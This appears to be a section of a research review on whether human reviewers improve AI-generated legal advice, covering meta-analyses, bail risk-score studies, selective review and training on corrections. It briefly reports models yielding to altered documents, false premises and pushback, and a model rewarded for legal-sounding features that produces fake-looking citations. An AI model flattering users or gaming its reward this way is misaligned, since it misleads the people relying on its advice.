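Vals AI's figures don't show how much a lawyer could improve the AI's answers. It reports that the AI tools beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 percentage points, and that where the lawyers did better, they won by an average of 9 points. Those margins would put the AI tools about 21 points ahead overall, but the actual lead was 5 to 9 points, so Vals AI must have calculated the margins on a different basis from the overall scores. A simple, direct test would be to give the lawyers the AI's answers, let them make changes, and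 have the same graders score the result.

### How often teams beat both

Outside law, researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 of them, published between 2020 and mid-2023. The same researchers published an update in October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. Both put the results of different experiments on a common scale called Hedges' g:

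g = J × (average team score − average comparison score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary, and J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples. If the team and the comparison score equally well, g is 0. The researchers test for complementarity by comparing the team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
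|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Results that include the AI alone | All 370 | 171 of 1,955 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but the average team did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would have done alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 places the average team at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results. The last row shows that more than nine in ten of the newer results, like the legal trials, lack a score for the AI alone.

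The 2024 analysis also found that teams outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one experiment. Two of the tasks show the contrast clearly, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
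|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who do barely better than guessing, as with the hotel reviews, overrule it in the wrong cases. In law, this would make a housing specialist a better reviewer than a general volunteer.

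The AI was more accurate than the students on every requirement, so on this pattern the default-judgment team should have done worse than the AI, but it did equally well. The highlighted quotations may explain this, because students who were worse than the AI at finding the evidence could still recognize it when they saw it. In the 2024 analysis, adding an explanation to the AI's advice made no significant difference to whether teams beat both the human alone and the AI alone. But a student can check whether a quotation from the file supports the answer, while an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong.

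The averages are a poor guide to any particular legal task because results varied greatly between experiments, and chance explains only a small part of that variation. Comparing a human-AI team with whichever of the two scored higher alone also slightly understates the team's relative performance, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. In the update, AI agents chose the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step. But the update agrees with the 2024 analysis while using almost entirely different studies, so a few extraction errors are unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

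Clear exceptions include *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points on average, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, raised them by 16. The gap between the two models' scores was much larger when they worked alone. A service that chose its AI only by benchmark score could therefore overestimate how much a better model would improve its advisers' work.

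*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. People can hardly learn when to trust a system if they never find out which of its answers were wrong. Advice services often lack this feedback too. The adviser who approves a letter to our tenant's landlord may never hear whether the tenant got her deposit back.

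In the update, teams did better against both baselines when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work is the update's most promising lead, but it needs testing before anyone relies on it, because those experiments may have differed in other ways and the 2024 analysis found only three that assigned the parts in advance. In the default-judgment study, the student and the assistant both judged every requirement. In a deposit dispute, the adviser could instead phone the tenant to ask when she sent her address, and leave the AI to find the statute and count the days.

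## Whether reviewers remove more errors than they add

Whether review leaves tenants with better advice depends on how many errors the adviser fixes, how many false corrections she makes and how often the AI was wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong. The reviewer finds and fixes a share *d* of those wrong answers, and she wrongly changes a share *f* of the right ones. The error rate after review is:

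e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The part before the plus sign is the errors she leaves in place, and the part after it is the errors she adds. Review helps only if she fixes more answers than she spoils, so *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Solving for *e* gives the condition:

e > f / (d + f)

Here is what happens to 1,000 answers if the reviewer fixes 60% of the errors and makes 5% of the right answers wrong (*d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05, both invented for illustration).

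| | AI wrong 20% of the time | AI wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before review | 200 | 50 |
| Errors she fixes | 120 | 30 |
| Right answers she spoils | 40 | 47.5 |
| Wrong answers after review | 120 (12%) | 67.5 (6.75%) |

The break-even error rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 7.7%. If the AI is wrong less often than that, this reviewer adds more errors than they remove.

As the AI improves, a reviewer has to spoil a smaller share of its right answers to keep making it more accurate. When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a reviewer who fixes 60% of its errors removes more errors than she adds only if she spoils less than 15% of the right answers. That limit falls to 3.2% when the AI is wrong 5% of the time and to 0.6% when it is wrong 1% of the time. Fixing more of the errors would not raise the limit much. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is only about 1%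 even for a reviewer who fixes every error.

If each error a reviewer fixes would have done ten times as much harm as each one she introduces, the harm-weighted break-even point drops from 7.7% to 0.8%. A service might therefore keep reviewing advice on evictions, where tenants who miss a deadline can lose their homes, long after it has stopped reviewing simple deposit questions.

The formula also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but both may depend on the AI. A better model may leave only errors that are hard to see, which would lower *d*. The AI and the reviewer may also be wrong about the same things, for instance if both rely on a guide written before the statute changed. But *f* would fall too if the reviewer made fewer changes as the drafts improved.

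To measure *d* and *f*, a researcher needs the AI's draft, the reviewed version and the right answer to each question, but most experiments on legal tasks lack a score for the unedited draft.

### How many errors people catch

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* comes closest to measuring whether reviewers remove more errors than they add. The students in the study caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but their final accuracy was within about a percentage point of the assistant's own. They must therefore have changed at least about 3% of its correct recommendations to wrong ones, which cancelled most of the gain from catching errors.

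How many errors people catch seems to depend on their expertise and their stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's online piecework site for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used experts doing work like their own. Three other studies with such experts found much weaker evidence of it. This is encouraging for review by a housing specialist, although an expert in an experiment may be more alert than one with 40 drafts to review.

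The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and also when they had a favorable attitude toward AI. Correcting also tends to take more work than approving in advice services, where an adviser can approve a draft with one click but has to rewrite the letter if she disagrees. Services could counter this by making approval take some thought too, for example by having the adviser enter the date from which the deadline runs before she sees the AI's date.

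These pressures probably grow as errors become rarer. If the AI is wrong in 1% of its drafts, an adviser reads about 100 drafts for each one that needs fixing. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a study from India, surveyed 380 law students and found that those who had come across a fabricated citation said they verified AI output more often. Encountering errors may teach people to check, but the answers are self-reported, and careful students may simply notice more fabrications. If experience does drive checking, reviewers of a more reliable system have less to prompt them to check. A service could test this by inserting known errors into its advisers' queues at different rates and counting how many they catch.

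Reviewers may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than inattention. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions of risk did not, so new information can't account for the effect. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who followed the recommendation may be blamed less if a released defendant commits a crime. An adviser might approve a draft for a similar reason, because a false correction would be her mistake alone.

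Training can steer people toward using AI for work that is easier to check. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One got an AI assistant and training on how to use it, another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. The judges trained to use the assistant used it about four times as much as those who got it with the general course. They also asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more effort to verify, and used it more for improving and summarizing text.

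In a district with typical exposure to the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. Appeals are only a rough guide to errors, since people appeal some correct rulings and don't appeal mistakes they fail to notice. The experiment suggests that judges can work faster with AI without an obvious loss of quality, but it doesn't measure *d*.

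### Whether explanations help reviewers

An AI's explanation of its answer can make the AI's errors harder to catch. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* cites several experiments in which free-form text explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. It also cites evidence that a language model's explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Explanations worked better when they pointed people to evidence they could check, such as quotations from a case file.

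A draft that quotes the law accurately can still contain an error, though. The draft to our tenant might quote the 30-day rule word for word but count the days from the wrong date, May 31.

Splitting an answer into separate claims may also help reviewers. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work. The lawyers said they check it claim by claim and then look for anything missing. The researchers built software that splits an answer about a contract into claims for the reviewer to judge one at a time. On 150 answers, two experts agreed on correctness 88% of the time with the software and 77% of the time when they rated whole answers. Their agreement on relevance barely changed, at 54% and 53%. More agreement doesn't prove that the experts caught more errors, because both could have missed the same one.

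### When judges override a risk score

Some of the most detailed evidence on harmful corrections comes from the pretrial risk scores that Green criticized. These scores estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and the judge can override the recommendation that comes with them.

Researchers can't simply count judges' mistakes, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) overcame this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

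The method compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the researchers ask what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge detained some of those defendants, so the researchers have to estimate how they would have behaved. Cases reach the city's judges more or less at random within a given shift, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. When judges released nearly everyone below a certain risk score, the behavior of the defendants they released therefore shows roughly how that whole group would behave. The researchers plotted all 62 judges' release rates against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

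The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. For 69% of the judges, choosing whom to release at random would have worked better, though this figure is uncertain (the standard error is 14 percentage points). On average, the overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. That share was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody.

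The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the override rate doesn't identify a good reviewer. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

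An advice service would have trouble identifying the best 10% of its reviewers. Even with about 600 cases per judge on average, the estimates for the city's individual judges were generally too imprecise to rely on.

### A randomized trial with a different result

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge saw a risk assessment called the PSA and its recommendation. The published results are interim and cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled.

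Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it from about 70% of cases to 75%, but did not make their decisions measurably more accurate. The researchers also estimated how the PSA would have done with no judge. They couldn't observe this, because a defendant who got cash bail might have behaved differently with a signature bond, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even with this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it than the judges did.

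| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release or detain | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Source of random variation | Which judge heard the case | Whether the judge saw the PSA |
| How the algorithm alone is judged | At the same release rate as each judge | On the recommendations it actually made |
| Judges compared with the algorithm alone | Most did worse | Judges imposed less needless cash bail |
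| Judges with the algorithm compared with judges without it | Not tested | No clear difference |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study evaluates the algorithm on its own. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of the Dane County cases, while judges who hadn't seen it imposed cash bail in about 25%. The PSA's harshness counts against it in that comparison. Angelova and colleagues remove any difference in harshness by matching the release rates, so they compare only how well judges and the algorithm tell risky defendants from safe ones. The PSA might look better if the county had set a higher threshold for recommending cash bail.

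The Dane County results also depend on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the basic error formula leaves out. For missed court dates, the judges alone did clearly better than the PSA if one needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court date. For violent crime, they did better even if a new violent crime is nearly three times as bad as a needless cash bail. None of the weights Ben-Michael and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 100, clearly favored the PSA.

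The city's algorithm may also have been a stronger tool for its setting than the PSA was for Dane County, because the city had developed it on local defendants and updated it several times. The Wisconsin trial has a cleaner design, since the researchers controlled who saw the score, but far fewer cases. The two studies agree about overrides, since Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear evidence that judges who saw the PSA were good at knowing when to override it.

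*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that AI tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The large effect Albright found is compatible with this because it concerns only marginal cases.

### How far risk scores resemble legal advice

A judge can't look up whether a risk score is right, because it is a prediction. Legal advice usually comes with reasons and sources, so an adviser can open the statute and see whether the deadline is 14 days or 30. She can also phone the tenant, or correct one sentence and leave the rest alone. The city's judges generally decided from a short report before the hearing, without talking to the defendant. Good advisers should therefore do better than the judges did, at least on errors they can check against a source or with a client.

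Judgment prediction is much closer to a risk score. A lawyer who changes a forecast that the court will award half the deposit relies mostly on her own sense of how judges behave, and she may not learn the outcome for months. The bail studies give reason to be cautious about that kind of correction.

They also suggest which corrections to trust. The better judges apparently improved on the algorithm by using relevant facts it lacked. An adviser does something similar when she changes a draft because the tenant has just told her about the June 20 letter. If she changes it because a recent case went badly, she is acting more like the judges who reacted to another person's crime.

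Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a language model, Llama 3, in place of the PSA. It recommended even more needless cash bail than the judges imposed, and it had a higher overall error rate. But Llama 3 is now old, and it saw only a dozen facts about each defendant, the same ones the PSA used. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do with a full case file.

### Sending only doubtful answers to a person

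If a reviewer does harm when errors are rare, a service can try to send her only the answers likely to be wrong. In an invented example, the AI gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and an automatic check picks out 200 doubtful answers that include 35 of the 50. The error rate among those 200 is 17.5%, above the 7.7% break-even point. The reviewer from the earlier example fixes 21 of the 35 errors and spoils about 8 of the 165 right answers. The 14 errors she leaves, the 8 answers she spoils and the 15 errors the check missed add up to about 37 wrong answers. If she had reviewed all 1,000, there would have been about 67.

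Having a reviewer correct the answers that a check flags works only if the check is good at finding errors. If it picked 200 answers at random, about 10 would be wrong. The reviewer would fix six of those but introduce errors into nine or ten correct answers, leaving more errors than if no one had reviewed them.

Enguehard and colleagues, who work for the contract software company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, tested selective review with LeMAJ. One language model answers a question about a contract, and another splits the answer into separate claims. It labels each claim correct, incorrect or irrelevant and adds any important points that are missing. The answer gets two scores:

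- **Correctness** is the number of correct claims divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones.
- **Relevance** combines two shares in an F1 score: how many of the accurate claims are relevant, and how many of the points that should be in the answer are there.

Humans do not review an answer if it scores 1 for correctness and at least 0.80 for relevance. The relevance threshold is 0.85 for the contracts from LegalBench, a public test set.

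| | Robin AI's contracts | LegalBench contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 870 | 150 |
| Cleared without review | 270 (31%) | 51 (34%) |
| Experts' average correctness rating for cleared answers | 0.97 to 1, depending on the type of contract | 0.96 |
| Estimated review time | From 107 hours to about 74 | From 8.25 hours to 5.45 for one reviewer |

Enguehard and colleagues report time savings of up to 50% on the company's contracts and up to 30% on LegalBench. The 50% applies only to nondisclosure agreements, and the saving across all nine contract types is about 31%. The LegalBench times were calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that every answer takes equally long to review. The cleared answers are probably easier to review than the rest, so the real saving may be smaller.

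The correctness ratings are high but hard to interpret. An average of 0.96 across 51 answers could mean that two were completely wrong or that eight were only mostly right. Typically, more than 90% of answers were fully correct before any sorting, so a random selection would also have scored well. The selective review test apparently left out the 20 wrong or partly wrong answers that the researchers had written to test LeMAJ's scoring. Including them would have shown more directly whether LeMAJ clears bad answers.

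There is some reason to worry that it would, because the language models in the study often mislabeled incorrect claims and missing points, the two things that matter most here. On a set in which human experts marked 24 claims as incorrect, Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked 41 and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku marked none. A model like Haiku would give every answer a perfect correctness score. These models date from 2024, and current ones should be much better, but a service would still need to test its own checker on known errors.

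A system can also flag doubtful facts within a case instead of doubtful answers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Legal Judgment Prediction with Multi-Stage Case Representation Learning*, had 12 judges and law students decide 50 real Chinese cases, six with an early prediction system and six without. The system highlighted key passages from the court debate and marked a fact as uncertain if its estimated probability was between 45% and 55%. The group with the system identified facts and decided claims more accurately, but the groups were small, and the highlighting may have helped as much as the warnings. When the researchers corrected the system's facts by hand, its predictions also improved significantly, so a reviewer's time may be better spent on the facts than on the final verdict.

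Any method that uses the AI's confidence to find errors will miss those it makes with high confidence. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, the rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7%, and recent changes to Indian statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the law on enforcing contracts, caused particular trouble. A model that learned the old rule from thousands of documents may have no information about the change. Similarly, a checker that sees only our tenant's first message and the deposit statute would have no information about the June 20 letter. A service that uses selective review can estimate how many such errors get through by sending a random sample of the cleared answers to a specialist who also speaks to the client.

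## Whether expert corrections improve the system's later answers

Suppose a chatbot drafts a letter telling a tenant that the landlord has 14 days to return the deposit, and an adviser changes the deadline to 30 days. This fixes the letter, but whether the next tenant gets the right deadline depends on where the correction goes. A correction made in the chat usually lasts until the conversation ends. One added to the system's instructions or guidance notes lasts until somebody removes it, and one used to train the model lasts as long as developers use that version.

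### Corrections within a conversation

A model may accept the adviser's correction only because it treats whatever the user writes as more reliable than its own answer, in which case it would accept "21 days" from a confused colleague just as readily. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore measures both how often a rebuttal turns a right answer wrong and how often it turns a wrong answer right. Both rates are needed because a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score on the first and the worst possible score on the second.

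In law, the clearest evidence comes from giving models documents rather than arguments. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU law affects another, for example by repealing it. The models answered from memory, then with the relevant EU documents, and then with subtly altered versions in which, say, a rule took effect on a different date. Their prompt allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

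| Model | From memory | With correct documents | With altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

With the altered documents, three of the four models scored below the 25% or so expected from guessing, so the documents steered them toward particular wrong answers. Llama gained least from the correct documents and lost least from the altered ones. Both the gains and the losses occur because the models treat the supplied text as the law.

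Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy, which is a little harsh, since a lawyer given a well-forged regulation and nothing to compare it with might also get the answer wrong. But Gemini had answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory, so the altered documents must have displaced a right answer on more than half of all questions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be misled less often.

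False-premise questions test whether a model objects when the user has the law wrong. Lowry's *AI Might Not Be Much of a Near-Term Threat to Legal Jobs* recounts an early example in which researchers asked a model why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the US same-sex marriage case, and it failed to point out that she hadn't. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) includes 51 questions that misstate Islamic law. GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted 18% to 25% of the false premises, and most of the weaker models did worse. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt could worsen results when a model didn't know the relevant law, apparently because it copied the pattern of the examples. An adviser who adds sample answers to a chatbot's instructions should therefore check how it handles false-premise questions.

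Pushback that contains no information is even less useful. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested models on non-legal questions and then asked, "Are you sure?" Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected ten wrong answers but changed nine right ones to wrong, raising its total from 131 correct answers to 132. GPT-5.2 was much less stable. *Not One Belief* (2026), also outside law, reports that challenges containing no information turned right answers wrong without correcting wrong ones.

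In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), models under repeated pressure changed up to 50% of their initially wrong answers and about 10% of their right ones. Whether such changes improve accuracy overall depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with, as it does with a human reviewer. If a model starts with 90 right answers out of 100, these rates would change nine right answers and at most five wrong ones, and some of those five would change to another wrong answer.

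Pasting in the statute, or telling it about the June 20 letter, would help our adviser more than telling the chatbot to think again. The results on altered documents are still a reason for her to check that she has pasted the right statute.

### Corrections to the sources and instructions

A guidance note can prevent an error for every later tenant if the error came from not having the right law. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) separate that kind of error from others in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*. They had three models write essays on 21 exam questions in three ways: with the question alone, with sample answers from other exams, and with those sample answers plus the relevant statutes, selected by a legally trained team member. Seven law faculty members, one for each subject, graded the 189 essays and commented on 104 of them.

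| Experts' complaint | Question alone | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable format | 10 of 36 (28%) | 2 of 32 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Missing or wrong statute | Not reported | 11 of 32 (34%) | 6 of 36 (17%) |
| Weak application to the facts | 13 of 36 (36%) | 10 of 32 (31%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |

Giving the system sample answers mostly fixed the format of its answers, and giving it statutes reduced its errors about statutes, but complaints about how it applied the law to the facts stayed at around 30%. In our tenant's case, a note explaining that the 30 days start when the landlord gets her new address in writing would correct the chatbot's statement of the rule. The note wouldn't settle whether a text message counts as writing, or make the chatbot detect that her June 20 letter had the wrong apartment number.

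The numbers are small, and a gap as large as the one between 11 of 32 and 6 of 36 would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the statutes had no effect. Comments were also optional, and only one person graded each essay. A separate check of every law and precedent mentioned in all 189 essays gives firmer support. With the statutes added, the share of false references fell from 31% to 23% for OpenAI's o3 and from 18% to 5% for Claude 3 Opus, but barely changed for GPT-4o. Grades rose much less consistently. Claude's average rose from 30 to 37 out of 100, while o3 and GPT-4o gained about a point each.

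Those models are old and the essays were mostly poor. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) makes a similar comparison with 33 models, including some of the strongest available in November 2026. The questions come from Thai court decisions, and three language models grade each answer on the 0-to-10 scale that Thai bar examiners use. The top scorer, Claude Fable 5.1, got 7.40 from memory and 7.78 when it could search the statutes. The five best models scored between 7.58 and 8.04 when the researchers gave them the exact sections the court had relied on.

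So, at least on this test, a better library can now do little to improve the strongest models' answers, and their remaining problems are mostly with reasoning. It can still help a cheaper model a great deal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 2.6 points higher, at 6.39, when it could search. But six of the smaller models did slightly worse with the search tool than without it, mainly because they rarely or never used it. If a tenants' service writes excellent notes for a model that doesn't look them up, the model's answers won't improve.

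### Corrections in training

An adviser who rewrites a draft leaves behind two documents, the original and her version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes three ways to learn from them:

- **As an example.** The model trains on the edited version as the answer it should have given.
- **As a preference.** The edited version and the original form a pair, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the first than like the second.
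- **As a reward.** The model gets a higher reward the less the adviser had to change.

The size of an edit can be a misleading measure of its importance. Changing "14 days" to "30 days" alters two characters, while making the greeting friendlier may alter fifty. A system that weighted edits by the number of characters changed would learn more about greetings than about deadlines.

Preferences often pass through a second model, called a reward model, which learns to score answers. If it gives answer A the score *r*ₐ and answer B the score *r*ᵦ, the usual formula for the chance that a lawyer prefers A is:

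P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)))

If the reward model scores one answer two points higher than another, it gives an 88% probability that a lawyer would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers adjust the reward model until its probabilities fit the lawyers' choices, then train the main model to write answers that score well. This training applies the lawyers' preferences to answers they have never seen, along with any mistakes the reward model made about those preferences.

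Precise feedback seems to help. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people marked the passages they liked and disliked and said why. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each version formed a pair with the one before. This worked better than ranking whole answers or rewriting them completely. The study wasn't about law, but the method suits legal work well because when two letters differ only in the deadline, there is little doubt about what was wrong.

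The evidence that such training makes legal answers more accurate is thin. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) trained two small models on bar exam questions. Llama 3 peaked at 54% after 20 training samples and Llama 2 at 37% after 225, both below the human baseline of 67.5%. Part of what the models learned was how to format an answer. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) used preference pairs to train a model that summarizes court rulings. The reward model overfitted, learning the particular training pairs instead of a general pattern, so the researchers cut its training to a single pass. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with a reference summary, so leaving out the word "not" would barely lower the score.

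*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models pick the better of two legal answers, using 1,331 pairs that people had checked. General-purpose models did best, led by Claude Opus 4.7 at 87%, and training on legal preferences brought only limited and inconsistent gains. Showing the judging model a correct reference answer helped more reliably, for example raising GPT-5.2's accuracy from 81% to 89%. Expert answers may therefore be more useful as reference material than as training data, though the test covered judging answers, not writing them.

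*NitiBench+* is a better test of training because 500 of its questions are secret. Developers had further trained nine of the models on Thai or legal text. OpenThai 2.0 27B scored 5.10 with the search tool, below the 5.48 of the Qwen model it was based on. SEA-LION's 30-billion-parameter model scored 2.45, which was better than its parent model's 1.62 but still poor. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a commercial model with extra legal training, invented 11% of the statute sections it cited from memory, compared with 15% for its parent model. Claude Fable 5.1, a general-purpose model, invented none of the more than 6,000 it cited.

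None of these studies trained a model on lawyers' corrections to a working advice system and then measured its accuracy on new cases. The closest is probably *LeCoDe*, in which training on real lawyers' words helped a small model collect somewhat more facts in interviews. A service can run this test itself by holding back a few hundred past questions, training on the rest, and then measuring the model's accuracy on the questions it held back.

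Whether expert corrections improve later answers depends partly on what they reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that a program rewarded for surface features of legal writing, such as citations, Latin terms and formal structure. Such training can produce long, authoritative-sounding text with unverified citations and no answer. Every case name the researchers extracted from the trained model's output had a plausible form, so only a database search could have exposed a fake. Lawyers who approve impressive-looking drafts without reading the cited cases would teach a model much the same thing.

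### Document review, where lawyers have retrained software for years

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document the other side requests, which can mean sorting through hundreds of thousands of emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, and a classifier learns from these labels to rank the rest. The lawyers then label more documents, often those ranked highest, and the classifier learns from those too. Researchers measure recall, the share of relevant documents the process finds, and precision, the share of its selections that are relevant.

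Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack made the best-known early case for technology-assisted review in 2011, using five document requests and a collection of Enron emails. The technology-assisted reviews averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, while manual reviews by law students and professional reviewers averaged 59% recall and 32% precision. With the technology, people had to read only about 2% of the documents. But the difference in recall was not statistically significant. The comparison also covered just two of the 11 participating teams, chosen because they seemed most likely to beat manual review. One was Cormack's own team, and the other relied on carefully designed search queries.

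The latest dispute concerns a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, which used about 45,000 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. Keeling's *Results Are In* reports that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents with 18 hours of a lawyer's time, while a classifier and 24 reviewers found 64% in 1,123 hours. The AI tool's precision was lower, at 29% against 39%. Keeling co-wrote the study, and the account appeared on the website of Relativity, which sells the software.

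Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that the junior lawyers could reject documents the classifier had found, while nobody filtered the AI tool's selections. With the junior lawyers' filter applied to both, recall was 64% for the classifier and 59.5% for the AI tool. With no filter on either, recall was 97% and 88%. The classifier had therefore found most of the relevant documents missing from its final results, but lawyers had rejected them. The lawyers' review was still necessary because the classifier had sent them about three-quarters of the collection.

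Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the reviewers' errors also went back into the system. A wrongly rejected document dropped out of the results and became a training example of an irrelevant one. The team's standard quality check put recall at 100%, but it sampled only the documents already set aside, so it could not detect the reviewers' mistakes.

Even so, a classifier can sometimes outperform the people who trained it. Cormack and Grossman trained one on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' judgments, then compared its judgments and the lawyers' with a senior expert's. They measured overlap, the number of documents both sides marked relevant divided by the number either did. Overlap with the expert was 0.32 for the junior lawyers and 0.36 for the classifier. Only 73 documents in the expert's sample were relevant, so the difference could be luck, but it also has a sensible explanation. If tired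 reviewers make scattered mistakes, these largely cancel out because the classifier finds no pattern in them. It will still learn any misunderstanding of the request that all the reviewers share.

Mistakes have fewer chances to cancel out in legal advice than in document review. A document reviewer answers the same yes-or-no question thousands of times, and each label has an obvious meaning. When the adviser rewrites the tenant's letter, the system has to infer whether she was correcting the law, the facts or the tone, and which other tenants the change applies to. A document-review classifier also has to work for only one lawsuit, and lawyers can estimate its error rate from a random sample. Cameron notes that a chronology of events has no comparable set of correct answers to check it against, and the same is true of most advice.

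### Who corrects the experts

Experts often disagree. In earlier document-review studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, the overlap between different professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. Even when one archivist judged the same records twice, his two sets of judgments had an overlap of only 0.60 to 0.81. When Huang and colleagues rechecked a sample of their pairs of legal answers, the annotators agreed about 79% of the time.

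The Redgrave study's senior expert also revised some of his decisions. After seeing the AI tool's reasons for 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant but the tool had not, he reclassified ten as relevant. Keeling presents this as the AI helping an expert catch what he had missed. Cameron replies that no second expert checked the changes, so the AI may have persuaded the expert without being right. Nobody tested the reverse by challenging the documents he had marked relevant.

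Specialists can disagree about the law, which is a reason for an advice service to have a second specialist approve any correction before it becomes a rule or a training example. Suppose one adviser thinks a text message counts as written notice and another doesn't. If each corrects the system's drafts without review, the system will learn a mixture of both views, and the advice a tenant gets may depend on how she words her question.

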